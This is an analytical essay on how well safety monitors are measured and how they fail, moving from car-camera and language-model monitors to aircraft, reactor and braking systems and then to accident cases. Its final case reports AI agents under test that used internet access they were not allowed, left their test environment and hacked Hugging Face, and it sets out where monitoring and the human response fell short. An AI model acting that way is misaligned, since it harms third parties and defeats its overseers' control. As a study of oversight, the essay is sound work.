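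### Scoring monitors for car cameras

Researchers usually measure the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost of monitors for machine perception, as Dario and colleagues did for the runway images. Suppose a detector overlooks a vehicle in 20 of 100 images, and its monitor flags 12 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80. The safety gain is 12%, the residual hazard is 8% and the availability cost is 16%.

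In the example, the monitor flagged 28 images and caught 12 errors. Flagging 28 images at random would catch 5.6 errors on average, so the monitor is using some information about the images.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, included such a random monitor in their comparison. They ran a widely available object detector on photographs from a large driving dataset. They used each monitor to predict the detector's errors from weather, road type, time of day and image qualities such as brightness. One test counted only errors that could make the car hit a stopped vehicle ahead.

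| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Salvi and colleagues' own, based on fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

The neural network looks best on safety, but with so few dangerous errors in the test, its advantage over random rejection could easily be luck. Its figures imply that there were only about 13 such errors and that it caught 11. It rejected 77% of the images, and a monitor that rejected 77% at random would have caught ten on average.

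The fuzzy monitor reduced availability only slightly but prevented none of the dangerous errors. It also had the lowest safety gain in a second test, which counted every overlooked object, although the paper's abstract reports that it increased safety more than its rivals did. Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little safety left to gain because they had already restricted the detector to conditions in which it worked well. If so, the low hazard rate is probably due to the restriction rather than the monitor.

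The comparison is also rougher than it looks in the table. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the detector's error rate, which doesn't depend on the monitor, but the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%. The monitors may not all have been tested on the same number of images.

Salvi and colleagues tested the monitors on new photographs from the same dataset, so their results don't show how the monitors would perform in unfamiliar conditions. Detection can change drastically in such conditions, as it did when Dario and colleagues degraded their runway images.

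One response is to degrade images on purpose and train the monitor on them. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for software that reads German road signs. They added haze and blur in different strengths and combinations, measured the software's accuracy on each set of images, and gave each set a safety level based on that accuracy. For example, accuracy above 90% might count as normal operation, while accuracy below 20% might call for an emergency stop. The monitor learned to predict the safety level from the image.

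This is more useful than a monitor that only recognises unfamiliar images, because many unfamiliar images are harmless. But the monitor learns about the types of degradation its designers thought of. If it was trained on haze and blur, there is no particular reason to expect it to recognise the danger when a branch covers half a sign.

### Stopping a language model partway through

A monitor for a language model can check an answer while the model is still writing it. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a simple design called the CRC Monitor. A second model, the verifier, scores the answer after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as a score falls below a fixed threshold.

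The threshold comes from conformal calibration, which Ray used to limit misses. Here it limits false alarms. If k of n known safe answers would trigger an alarm, the rule requires

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit.

With 99 safe answers and a limit of 20%, the threshold can be raised as long as it flags no more than 19 of them. The guarantee again holds only on average, and only if future answers come from the same distribution as the calibration answers. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version that gives more confidence in the particular threshold chosen but catches fewer errors.

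*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that at the 20% limit the CRC Monitor caught about 80% of the wrong solutions that Mistral-7B, a small model, gave to mathematics problems, and about 75% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5. *E-valuator* (2025), a more elaborate method that uses the whole sequence of scores, had similar detection rates but raised its alarms later.

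A monitor can detect errors at similar rates on two models but produce very different shares of false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems correctly. In 1,000 of its solutions, the monitor would catch 75 of the 100 wrong ones, but if it used its full allowance of false alarms, it would also stop 180 of the 900 correct ones. About 70% of its alarms would be false. Mistral-7B solved only 26% of the problems, so at the same false alarm rate the monitor would stop 592 wrong solutions and 52 correct ones, and only 8% of its alarms would be false. The same monitor can therefore seem less reliable to the people who respond to its alarms when the model is better.

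The verifier made the largest difference to detection. The monitor caught about 99.5% of the harmful outputs in one collection of harmful text, using a verifier trained on examples from that collection. It caught about 32% in a set of conversations where people had tried to provoke harmful answers, using Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety model, as the verifier. *E-valuator* caught 54% with the same scores. False alarms stayed within the limit on both collections, so someone who saw only the false-alarm rate would not have known that detection was two-thirds lower on the second.

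The monitor also became weaker when Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics verifier with Mistral-7B's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to around 50%. Calibration kept false alarms under control in each case, but it couldn't make up for information missing from the scores.

### False blocks on ordinary agent runs

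An agent's monitor also has to let ordinary work through. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark through five general rules. Each rule required prior approval for one type of risky action, such as deleting something, making a payment or sending data to an outsider.

The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 36 of its 123 ordinary runs, or 29.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 38%. For other models, the share of ordinary runs flagged ranged from 16.7% to 34.8%. The type of work mattered even more:

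| GPT-4o's tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% |

Banking tasks involve payments whether or not an attacker is present. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the rules treated every payment as unapproved. In effect, the rules detected risky types of action, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. They consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking actions automatically. An operator who recorded real approvals might get far fewer false blocks.

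On a second benchmark, three independent rule-checking programs, one with a formally verified core, flagged the same 347 of 483 attacks, so a better checker would not have helped. The program that prepared the recordings for checking was less reliable. It searched for "ack" as a sign of approval and mistook the names of Slack tools for matches. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected this and a related error, the share of attacks flagged rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

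Late alarms reduce the protection further. In 52% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, early enough to intervene. In another 18%, it fired only on that call, so a monitor would have to block the call itself. A replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a block, or how many ordinary tasks would have failed. The 29.3% is the share of runs with at least one flag, so it isn't comparable with the 78% of individual calls that one of Ray's judges blocked.

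### Hazards outside the written conditions

Some false blocks come from rules that react to any change, even a harmless one. For example, somebody may alter a record after an agent has read it and planned an action. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared guards for this situation on 16 database operations, such as deleting a file or granting a user access. One guard blocked an action if anything in the system had changed, another if that particular record had changed, and a third only if the change broke a written condition for the action, such as "the approval is still valid".

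The first guard blocked all 1,600 actions that were still safe after a harmless change, the second blocked 80% of them, and the guard with written conditions blocked none. All three stopped every unsafe action that the written conditions covered.

Zheng and colleagues then tested five hazards that the conditions did not cover, with 20 trials of each. The guard that had looked perfect allowed the unsafe action every time. The two cruder guards blocked it for three of the five hazards, because the record had changed in those cases, so their excessive caution gave some protection against hazards that nobody had specified.

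The second guard was less effective when it relied on the agent to say which version of the record it had read. In a replay of proposals from three AI models, 4.9% of decisions then led to unsafe changes, compared with none when the system tracked the version itself. Agents were also less likely to retry an unsafe action when they were told specifically why it had been blocked. They tried again 48% of the time when Zheng and colleagues told them only that the record had changed, but 1.6% of the time when they learned which condition had failed and its current value.

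One of the five extra hazards was a file that another job had just started to use. Zheng and colleagues added a condition against deleting files in use. The guard then blocked the deletion in all 100 trials where the other job had finished registering its use before the deletion began, but it deleted the file in all 100 trials where the registration was still in progress. A further version, which makes registration and deletion take turns, made no unsafe deletions in either situation.

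An experiment can therefore refute a claim of safety much more easily than it can establish one. A single log entry during a pause can disprove "nothing happens until I approve it". A test set can show how well a guard handles the situations in it, and can support a limit on the guard's failure rate in similar ones. But the improved guard blocked every deletion in its first 100 trials, then failed when the timing changed. Another thousand trials with the original timing would not have revealed that failure. The final version's clean results also can't rule out a failure under untested conditions.

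## Safety records of monitors in service

A monitor's service record can reveal weaknesses that experiments miss, because everyday use involves conditions that no tester thought to include. It can also show whether the monitor prevents harm. But service records aren't designed as experiments, and the people who keep them may count only successes, never hear about minor accidents, or compare new machines with old ones. Fighter aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars all have monitors with long service records, and each record has different gaps.

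### Saves by the F-16's ground collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolls an F-16 level and pulls it up when its predicted path comes too close to the terrain. It needs no action from the pilot, so it also protects one who is distracted or unconscious. The system entered service on Block 40/50 F-16s in 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, but that count comes from an undated article and may be out of date. Defence Blog reproduces an earlier count of 9 aircraft and 10 pilots by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

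Counting a recovery as a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. That judgement is hard to dispute if the pilot was unconscious in a dive, but a pilot who was only distracted might have looked up in time. The designers left little room for such doubts by aiming to start each recovery at almost the last moment. Some judgement remains, though, and both counts come from organisations with an interest in the system's success.

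A count of saves also leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent, which are needed to calculate a failure rate. Suppose the ten saves were the only occasions on which an F-16 needed the system. Ten successes in ten independent demands would put the upper limit on its probability of failure on demand at about 26%, with 95% confidence. If two other aircraft had hit the ground because the system didn't act, the count of saves would still be ten, but the estimated failure rate would be 2 in 12, or 17%.

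Some crashes are hard to classify because the system is designed not to intervene during landings and aerial refuelling, and a pilot can override it. An engineer assessing the system might reasonably exclude a crash during landing because the system worked as designed, but an air force estimating how many aircraft it will lose has to count that crash.

A count of saves also leaves out nuisance activations. A system that pulled up needlessly on every flight could have the same ten saves, at least until pilots started turning it off. The engineers set the limit of 1.5 seconds to spare to avoid unnecessary recoveries, but only a count of those recoveries per flight hour would show whether they succeeded.

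The record is still good evidence that the system has saved lives in the kind of flying these F-16s do, but it is much weaker evidence about other aircraft. The system's predictions depend on how fast an F-16 can roll and climb, so designers would need a new flight model to fit the system to another type of aircraft. The ten saves would be evidence for the general method but not for the new model.

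### Estimating how often a reactor would fail to trip

A reactor trip, or scram, quickly shuts down the nuclear chain reaction. In reactors made by Westinghouse, instruments measure temperature, pressure and other conditions and send signals to two separate sets of logic circuits. If the readings meet the conditions for a trip, the logic circuits open the trip breakers. This cuts power to the mechanisms that hold up the control rods, and the rods drop into the core. According to *Westinghouse RPS System Description*, these reactors usually have 40 to 60 rod assemblies.

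The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has estimated the unavailability of these systems, the chance that they could not trip the reactor when needed. Counting failed trips would not have been enough. About 50 Westinghouse plants operated in the United States during the study period, 1984 to 1995. If each had faced two real demands a year, as in the example by Zhao and colleagues, there would have been 1,200 demands over the 12 years. With no failures, the rule of three would put an upper limit of 0.25% on the unavailability. At the same rate of demands, supporting a limit of 0.001% (10⁻⁵) would take 3,000 years without a failure.

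The NRC therefore used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that would prevent a trip. It took its component data from a national database of equipment failures and from the reports that plants file after significant events. Components provide far more evidence than complete trips because a plant has many of them and tests them regularly. But the result also depends on the tree, and even perfect component data won't correct it if the analysts leave out a way for the system to fail.

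The most important entries in such a tree are common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several components meant to back each other up. According to the NRC's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System*, common-cause failures of the trip breakers contributed less than 10% of the protection system's unavailability when the calculation left out manual trips by operators, and about 30% when it included them. In most earlier estimates, analysts had assumed that these failures would account for most of the unavailability.

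These shares also show how much manual trips help. A manual trip can make up for a failed instrument or logic circuit, but not for stuck breakers, because it has to open the same breakers as an automatic trip. The operator is therefore a valuable second channel but not an independent one. If manual trips leave the risk from the breakers unchanged, the rise in the breakers' share from under 10% to about 30% means that the total risk has fallen to roughly a third or less.

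The plants' own estimates varied widely enough to include the NRC's results. Two analyses can therefore give similar totals but disagree about the cause. An engineer who trusted the earlier estimates would have focused on the breakers, where the service data suggested improvements would help less.

The NRC found that several components failed less often as the 12 years went on and that none failed more often. It also found few significant common-cause failures and concluded that current practices appeared to be preventing them. That is encouraging, but it means the estimate for these failures, the most important kind, is based on few events.

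Unavailability measures only failures to trip when needed. The NRC study left out unnecessary trips, which have their own risks because a sudden shutdown puts demands on the cooling systems. The NRC's *Issue 112* describes a 1983 proposal by owners of Westinghouse plants to change how often the trip system was tested and how long parts of it could be out of service. The NRC expected the changes to make the system slightly less available but also to reduce inadvertent trips. The risk of a core melt after a failed trip would therefore rise, but unavailability alone would not show the benefit of fewer unnecessary shutdowns.

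The NRC studied each manufacturer's reactors separately instead of applying one manufacturer's record to another's. Its Westinghouse study covers particular types of logic and instrument channels and bases the analysis on a plant with four cooling loops. Its General Electric study covers reactors whose trip systems use relays. *Reliability Study* (Wierman, Beck and colleagues, 2002) analyses the trip systems in Combustion Engineering reactors from 1984 to 1998, and a companion volume by Wierman and colleagues does the same for Babcock & Wilcox reactors. A plant that replaces its old circuits with digital ones can still use its data on rods and breakers, but it needs new evidence for the software.

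### How researchers estimate the crashes that braking prevented

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras, radar or both to detect an imminent collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond adequately. It has by far the largest record of the three. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which US regulators and carmakers pool their data, matched equipment lists for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. The non-profit MITRE Corporation ran the analysis, which covers model years 2015 to 2023.

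Researchers can't observe a crash that didn't happen, and police reports don't record how far each car has driven. PARTS deals with both problems by comparing two kinds of crash. AEB should reduce the number of times a car hits the vehicle in front, but should make no difference to how often another vehicle hits it from behind. The second number therefore serves as a measure of how much the cars are on the road. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) gives these counts:

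| Cars | Hit the vehicle in front | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The ratio for cars with AEB is 58% lower. AEB may not account for all of that difference, because cars with AEB differ from those without it in other ways. They are newer, for example, and newer cars tend to have fewer crashes anyway. This is called confounding, where another difference between the groups affects the outcome and gets mistaken for the effect of the device. After adjusting for model year, driver age, weather, speed limit and other factors, PARTS estimated a 49% reduction (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%).

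That interval allows for chance, but not for errors in the method. PARTS had few recent cars without AEB to compare with, so it assumed that the trend among unequipped cars from 2015 to 2019 continued through 2023. The estimated improvement in AEB, from a 45.5% reduction for the 2015–2017 models to 51.6% for the 2021–2023 models, depends partly on this assumption. The problem will get worse, because soon there will be hardly any new cars without AEB. According to ClubAlfa's *Stellantis crosses the finish line as heavy-duty trucks finally get standard AEB*, all 20 carmakers that signed a voluntary pledge in 2016 now fit it to nearly all their US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds.

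The comparison also assumes that AEB does not change how often a car is hit from behind. A car that brakes suddenly for no reason could cause such a crash, and these extra crashes would make AEB look more effective than it is. If AEB made them 10% more common, the true reduction in front collisions would be about 44% instead of 49%. PARTS cites a separate comparison using mileage data that supports its choice of control crashes, so any such error is probably limited.

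Other gaps in the data make AEB look less effective than it is. PARTS knew which cars left the factory with AEB but not whether drivers had switched it off. It therefore estimated the benefit of owning a car with AEB, which is lower than the benefit of having AEB on if some drivers disable it. The benefit of ownership may be more useful to a regulator deciding whether to require AEB.

Drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police. If they fail to report the same share of front collisions with and without automatic emergency braking (AEB), the missing crashes cancel out in the ratio. But AEB also reduces the speed of crashes it can't prevent. If a serious collision becomes a slight bump that nobody reports, it is missing from the data and counts as prevented, even though AEB only made it less severe.

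### Other studies of automatic braking

General Motors and the University of Michigan estimated that AEB reduced injury crashes by 57% in GM cars from model years 2020 to 2024, according to CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026). This estimate isn't fully independent of the PARTS findings, since GM also supplies data to PARTS. German insurers used different data and found that collisions with a vehicle ahead, either moving or at the end of a queue, made up about 25% of the crashes they analysed in cars without AEB and 12.5% in cars with it, according to Europa Press' *Los sistemas ADAS reducen hasta un 50% las colisiones por alcance*. These are shares of crashes rather than rates, so differences in where and how the two groups drove could explain part of the gap.

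Insurance claims show a smaller benefit. Mazda (2026) reports a Highway Loss Data Institute analysis in which a basic package with AEB reduced claims for damage to other people's property by 13%. The two results are compatible because these claims include many crashes that AEB isn't designed to prevent. If front-to-rear collisions caused a quarter of all claims, a 49% reduction in those collisions would lower the total by about 12%. Mazda's most comprehensive package reduced claims by 39%, but it tended to include the newest version of each feature, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of any one feature.

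### Darkness, pedestrians and other weak spots

AEB's effectiveness varied widely around the 49% average. PARTS found that AEB prevented a smaller share of crashes in the dark, in bad weather, on wet or curved roads and at intersections. It was less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or large truck, though PARTS had few such crashes to analyse. It made no statistically significant difference in heavy-duty pickups.

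The benefit of automatic emergency braking (AEB) also depends on the severity of the crash. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) estimated that AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes with at least a moderate injury by 55.3%, but those with a serious or fatal injury by only 41.8%. PARTS suggests that the most severe crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB isn't designed to handle.

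The evidence on pedestrians is less consistent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by insurers, compared cars with and without AEB that detects pedestrians. Cars with it had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but there was no difference at night on roads without streetlights, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022). More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on such roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022).

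PARTS estimated a reduction of only 8.5%, with a confidence interval from 3.6% to 13.2%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap from the IIHS figure. One possible reason is that PARTS also counted cyclists and people on scooters, whom some systems may not be designed to detect. PARTS found no clear effect of darkness on pedestrian AEB. This doesn't contradict the IIHS finding, because PARTS had only about 4,200 relevant crashes among equipped cars and could easily have missed an effect.

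IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) suggests that clothing people wear to be seen by drivers may hide them from some pedestrian crash prevention systems. Average performance has improved steadily, but Jacob (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, reports that 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light in preliminary government tests.

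The name AEB now also covers a newer function in some cars, intersection AEB, which reacts to crossing traffic. CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Intersection AEB Handles Left Turns* (2026) reports that AAA, the American motoring association, tested four 2026 models. All four avoided every collision in a standard left-turn test, but three crashed when another vehicle turned into their path. The 49% reduction in front-to-rear crashes is no evidence about intersection AEB, which has to predict where a vehicle on a different road is going.

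### Why these monitors could earn strong claims

The three monitors have several advantages that most monitors of AI agents lack.

| Monitor | Hazard | Physical model | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground collision avoidance | Flying into the ground | How the aircraft rolls and climbs | Climbing with wings level |
| Reactor trip | A measured quantity passes its limit | How the rods stop the chain reaction | Shut down, with cooling |
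| Automatic emergency braking | Hitting something ahead | Distance, closing speed and braking strength | Slower or stationary |

A monitor's misses are easier to recognise when it guards against a narrow physical hazard. When an aircraft hits the ground, somebody investigates, and most serious car crashes lead to a police report. But if an AI assistant's monitor lets through an email containing personal data, there may be no visible damage and nobody to report it. A long record without known leaks could therefore mean either that the monitor caught every leak or that nobody noticed the ones it missed.

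The physical models help because the physics behind them doesn't change. New software or worn tyres can alter how hard a car brakes, but the same formula still gives its stopping distance, whereas no formula predicts how an attacker will word the next request. Drivers' behaviour can change, though, and those who trust AEB might pay less attention to the road. Field studies count crashes with real drivers, so the 49% already includes the effect of any such carelessness, which track tests would miss.

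If a system has a safe state it can reach, the monitor can act without first working out everything that has gone wrong. Whether that state is safe still depends on the surroundings. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a report in a magazine for truckers, describes 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks braked with no obstacle ahead. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane, where a stationary truck is a hazard.

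The three systems differ most in how many demands they have faced. AEB has faced enough ordinary collisions for researchers to compare its performance by weather, light and type of vehicle. Demands on the reactor systems were rare, so those studies also relied on component tests, and the F-16 system has only a short list of saves. Even for AEB, PARTS started with 2.1 million vehicles in relevant crashes but had too few deaths to produce a reliable estimate for fatal crashes alone.

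## Investigations of accidents in monitored systems

Investigators can reconstruct a single failure in detail, even when such failures are too rare for anyone to estimate their rate. Reports on failures involving an airliner, a self-driving test car, a stock broker and a group of AI agents show where the protection broke down. The problem may be with the monitor's sensing, decision or actuation, with the safe state it is meant to put the system in, or with the person who supervises it.

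### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board suddenly pitched nose down at 37,000 feet. The movement threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. After a three-year investigation, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau concluded in *In-flight upset* (2011) that the flight control computers had commanded the movement to protect the aircraft from a danger that did not exist.

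The computers react to the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large the wing stalls, so the computers push the nose down. Three separate units supply the measurement, and the computers filter it in case one unit goes wrong. For most measurements, the A330's computers simply took the middle one of the three values. The location of the angle-of-attack sensors made that less suitable, so the computers averaged the first two values and used the third only as a check. Their filter had these rules:

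- If the first or second value differed markedly from the others, the computers used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds.
- When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next values as valid.
- If a unit's error lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.

The filter could therefore handle either a brief spike or a lasting error. On this flight, however, the first unit produced a series of brief spikes and labelled them as valid. One spike started the 1.2-second period, and another was present when it ended. The computers averaged the false reading of 50.6° with the second unit's correct reading of 2.3°, got about 26°, and commanded the nose down. The middle value of the three readings would have stayed close to 2.3°, because the other two units were working normally.

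The captain pulled back on his control stick immediately, but this had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The system's fault detection then transferred control of the elevators, the surfaces that pitch the aircraft, to a second computer, which used the same filter. Less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, the second computer commanded another, milder one. Backup switching relies on a backup that doesn't share a fault with the component it replaces.

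In this case the sensing failed first, but the designers had expected occasional sensor failures and had built the filter to handle them. The decision rule should have prevented the false trip. The trip was so violent because actuation worked exactly as designed.

Airbus had introduced the weakness in 1991–92 while correcting a problem that flight tests had revealed in an earlier version of the filter. Its safety assessment listed a pitch-down due to a false high angle as something to guard against, but nobody identified the sequence of spikes that could cause one, whether in the assessment or in reviews, simulations and tests.

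The A330 and its sister model, the A340, had flown over 28 million hours with no other known case. The ATSB calculated a rate of less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, within the range that certification guidance allowed for a failure of this severity (10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹). But an estimate based on one event is imprecise. With 95% confidence, the upper limit is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, slightly above the range, so the record is consistent with the requirement but doesn't demonstrate that the aircraft met it.

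The same unit had produced spikes on the same aircraft in September 2006. The crew received false stall warnings for half an hour, but reported no effect on the flight path. An engineer who looked only at that flight could reasonably have concluded that the filter protected the aircraft from this fault.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car was a modified Volvo XC90 with an operator in the driver's seat, and the road was dry and had street lighting.

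The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive's report on the NTSB's findings. At 40 miles per hour, it would have been about 100 metres from her. But the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else. Each change reset its tracking of her movement, according to *Blind Spot*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, so it didn't detect that she was moving into the car's path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

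Braking hard at that point would still have greatly reduced the impact speed. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), the car had about 21.5 metres left. If it had braked immediately at 7 m/s², a reasonable figure for a hard stop on a dry road, it would have hit her at about 10 mph. If the brakes had taken half a second to respond, it would have hit her at about 27 mph. But Uber's developers had disabled their system's emergency braking and steering because both were known to behave erratically, so the car began to slow gradually instead.

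The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's computer was driving. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber said the Volvo system had been designed for a human driver and was incompatible with Uber's system at the time. The general data on automatic braking are only averages, so they can't show whether the Volvo system would have saved Herzberg.

Each of these decisions had a sensible reason. Erratic braking can cause a crash, and so can two systems competing for control of the brakes. But together the decisions left only the operator able to make an emergency stop. The car alerted her about 0.2 seconds before the impact, when it was less than four metres from the point of collision. No driver can react that quickly, so she would have had to notice the danger without the alert.

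Fortune (2019) reports that the operator was watching a video on a mobile device. She had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB. Less than five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Blaming only the operator would miss much of the problem, because Uber had given one person a job that depends on constant attention and had removed the other protections against a lapse.

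The sensors in this case detected the hazard in good time, but the system took another 4.4 seconds to reach a decision. Uber had disabled its own emergency braking because of concern about false trips, and the human supervisor wasn't looking. A monitor's detection rate doesn't matter if the people who run the system find its interventions intolerable and turn them off.

Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is evidence of an improvement in one situation, but the developers already knew the details of that situation.

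### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software error on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), and Knight settled the case without admitting or denying them.

A few days before the error, a Knight technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the stock exchanges, but had missed the eighth. On the eighth server, the signal that activated the new code on the others activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to split a customer's order into smaller ones and stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. But Knight had moved the part that counted the shares in 2005 and hadn't tested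 the function since, so the server kept sending orders after it had traded enough shares.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion in shares it didn't own.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Another part of the order system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the servers sending the orders.

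After the market opened, senior staff also saw an unusually large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders. At a steady pace, the unwanted positions would have grown by about $150 million a minute and exceeded the limit in about a second. The program that displayed the positions issued no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

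Knight had no procedure for halting the faulty system and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Its technicians tried to find the error while the system kept sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse. People under pressure may choose the wrong intervention even when they are right that one is needed.

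A kill switch would have limited Knight's loss, but Knight would still have held whatever it had bought and owed whatever it had sold. The safe state it could reach by stopping got worse as trading continued. If its positions had grown at a steady pace, a stop after one minute would have left about $150 million of them, compared with $6.65 billion after 45 minutes.

Knight had reviewed its controls the year before, when a new rule on market access was about to take effect. The review focused on listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. It didn't address what would happen if the order servers malfunctioned, or the fact that the program for watching positions couldn't block an order. Knight's staff concluded that the firm complied with the rule. They had good evidence that individual controls worked, and treated it as evidence that the controls were sufficient.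 Knight later paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC (2013) brought under that rule.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's technical report, published in August, records in detail when its staff received warnings and what they did.

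| Date in 2026 | Detection and response |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders opened a security incident and took the affected service offline |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resumed |
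| 11–13 July | The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool raised another alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders began stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI attributed the attack to its own agents and informed Hugging Face |
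| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the main attack. Staff investigated it and correctly traced the activity to a test, but misjudged how serious it was, so the failure on that occasion was in human judgement rather than detection. Information also failed to reach the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July, who didn't realise the significance of the behaviour that another team had noticed in May.

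Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says it used hindsight from its investigation to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the monitors in that comparison included those improvements, their success on this incident is weak evidence that they would catch a different one.

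Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert of 19 July. In the meantime, the agents gained more access to OpenAI's own systems. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the models in question had ended, but on 29 July they found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down. Nothing suggests that this version was attacking anyone, but the delay shows that a model can be hard to stop if nobody has a complete list of where it is running.

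OpenAI has since introduced two time limits. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors identify concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, the staff it pages then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that work will pause automatically if problems are unresolved, but according to both of OpenAI's documents, staff are responsible for pausing it. In August, OpenAI was still building a system to end tests when nobody answers an alert, and it described fully autonomous shutdown as an end goal.

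The rule's most important change is that staff must now justify continuing, whereas in June they continued because they saw no need to stop. It still might not have changed the decision on 27 June, because the staff who handled that alert had found an explanation for the activity and wrongly considered the alert resolved, and the time limit applies only to unresolved alerts. If staff used both half-hours in full, a pause could also come an hour after the first sign of trouble. That would be a great improvement on 19 July, but Knight lost control of its trading and built up its positions in less than an hour.

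### Measurements that would have exposed the faults

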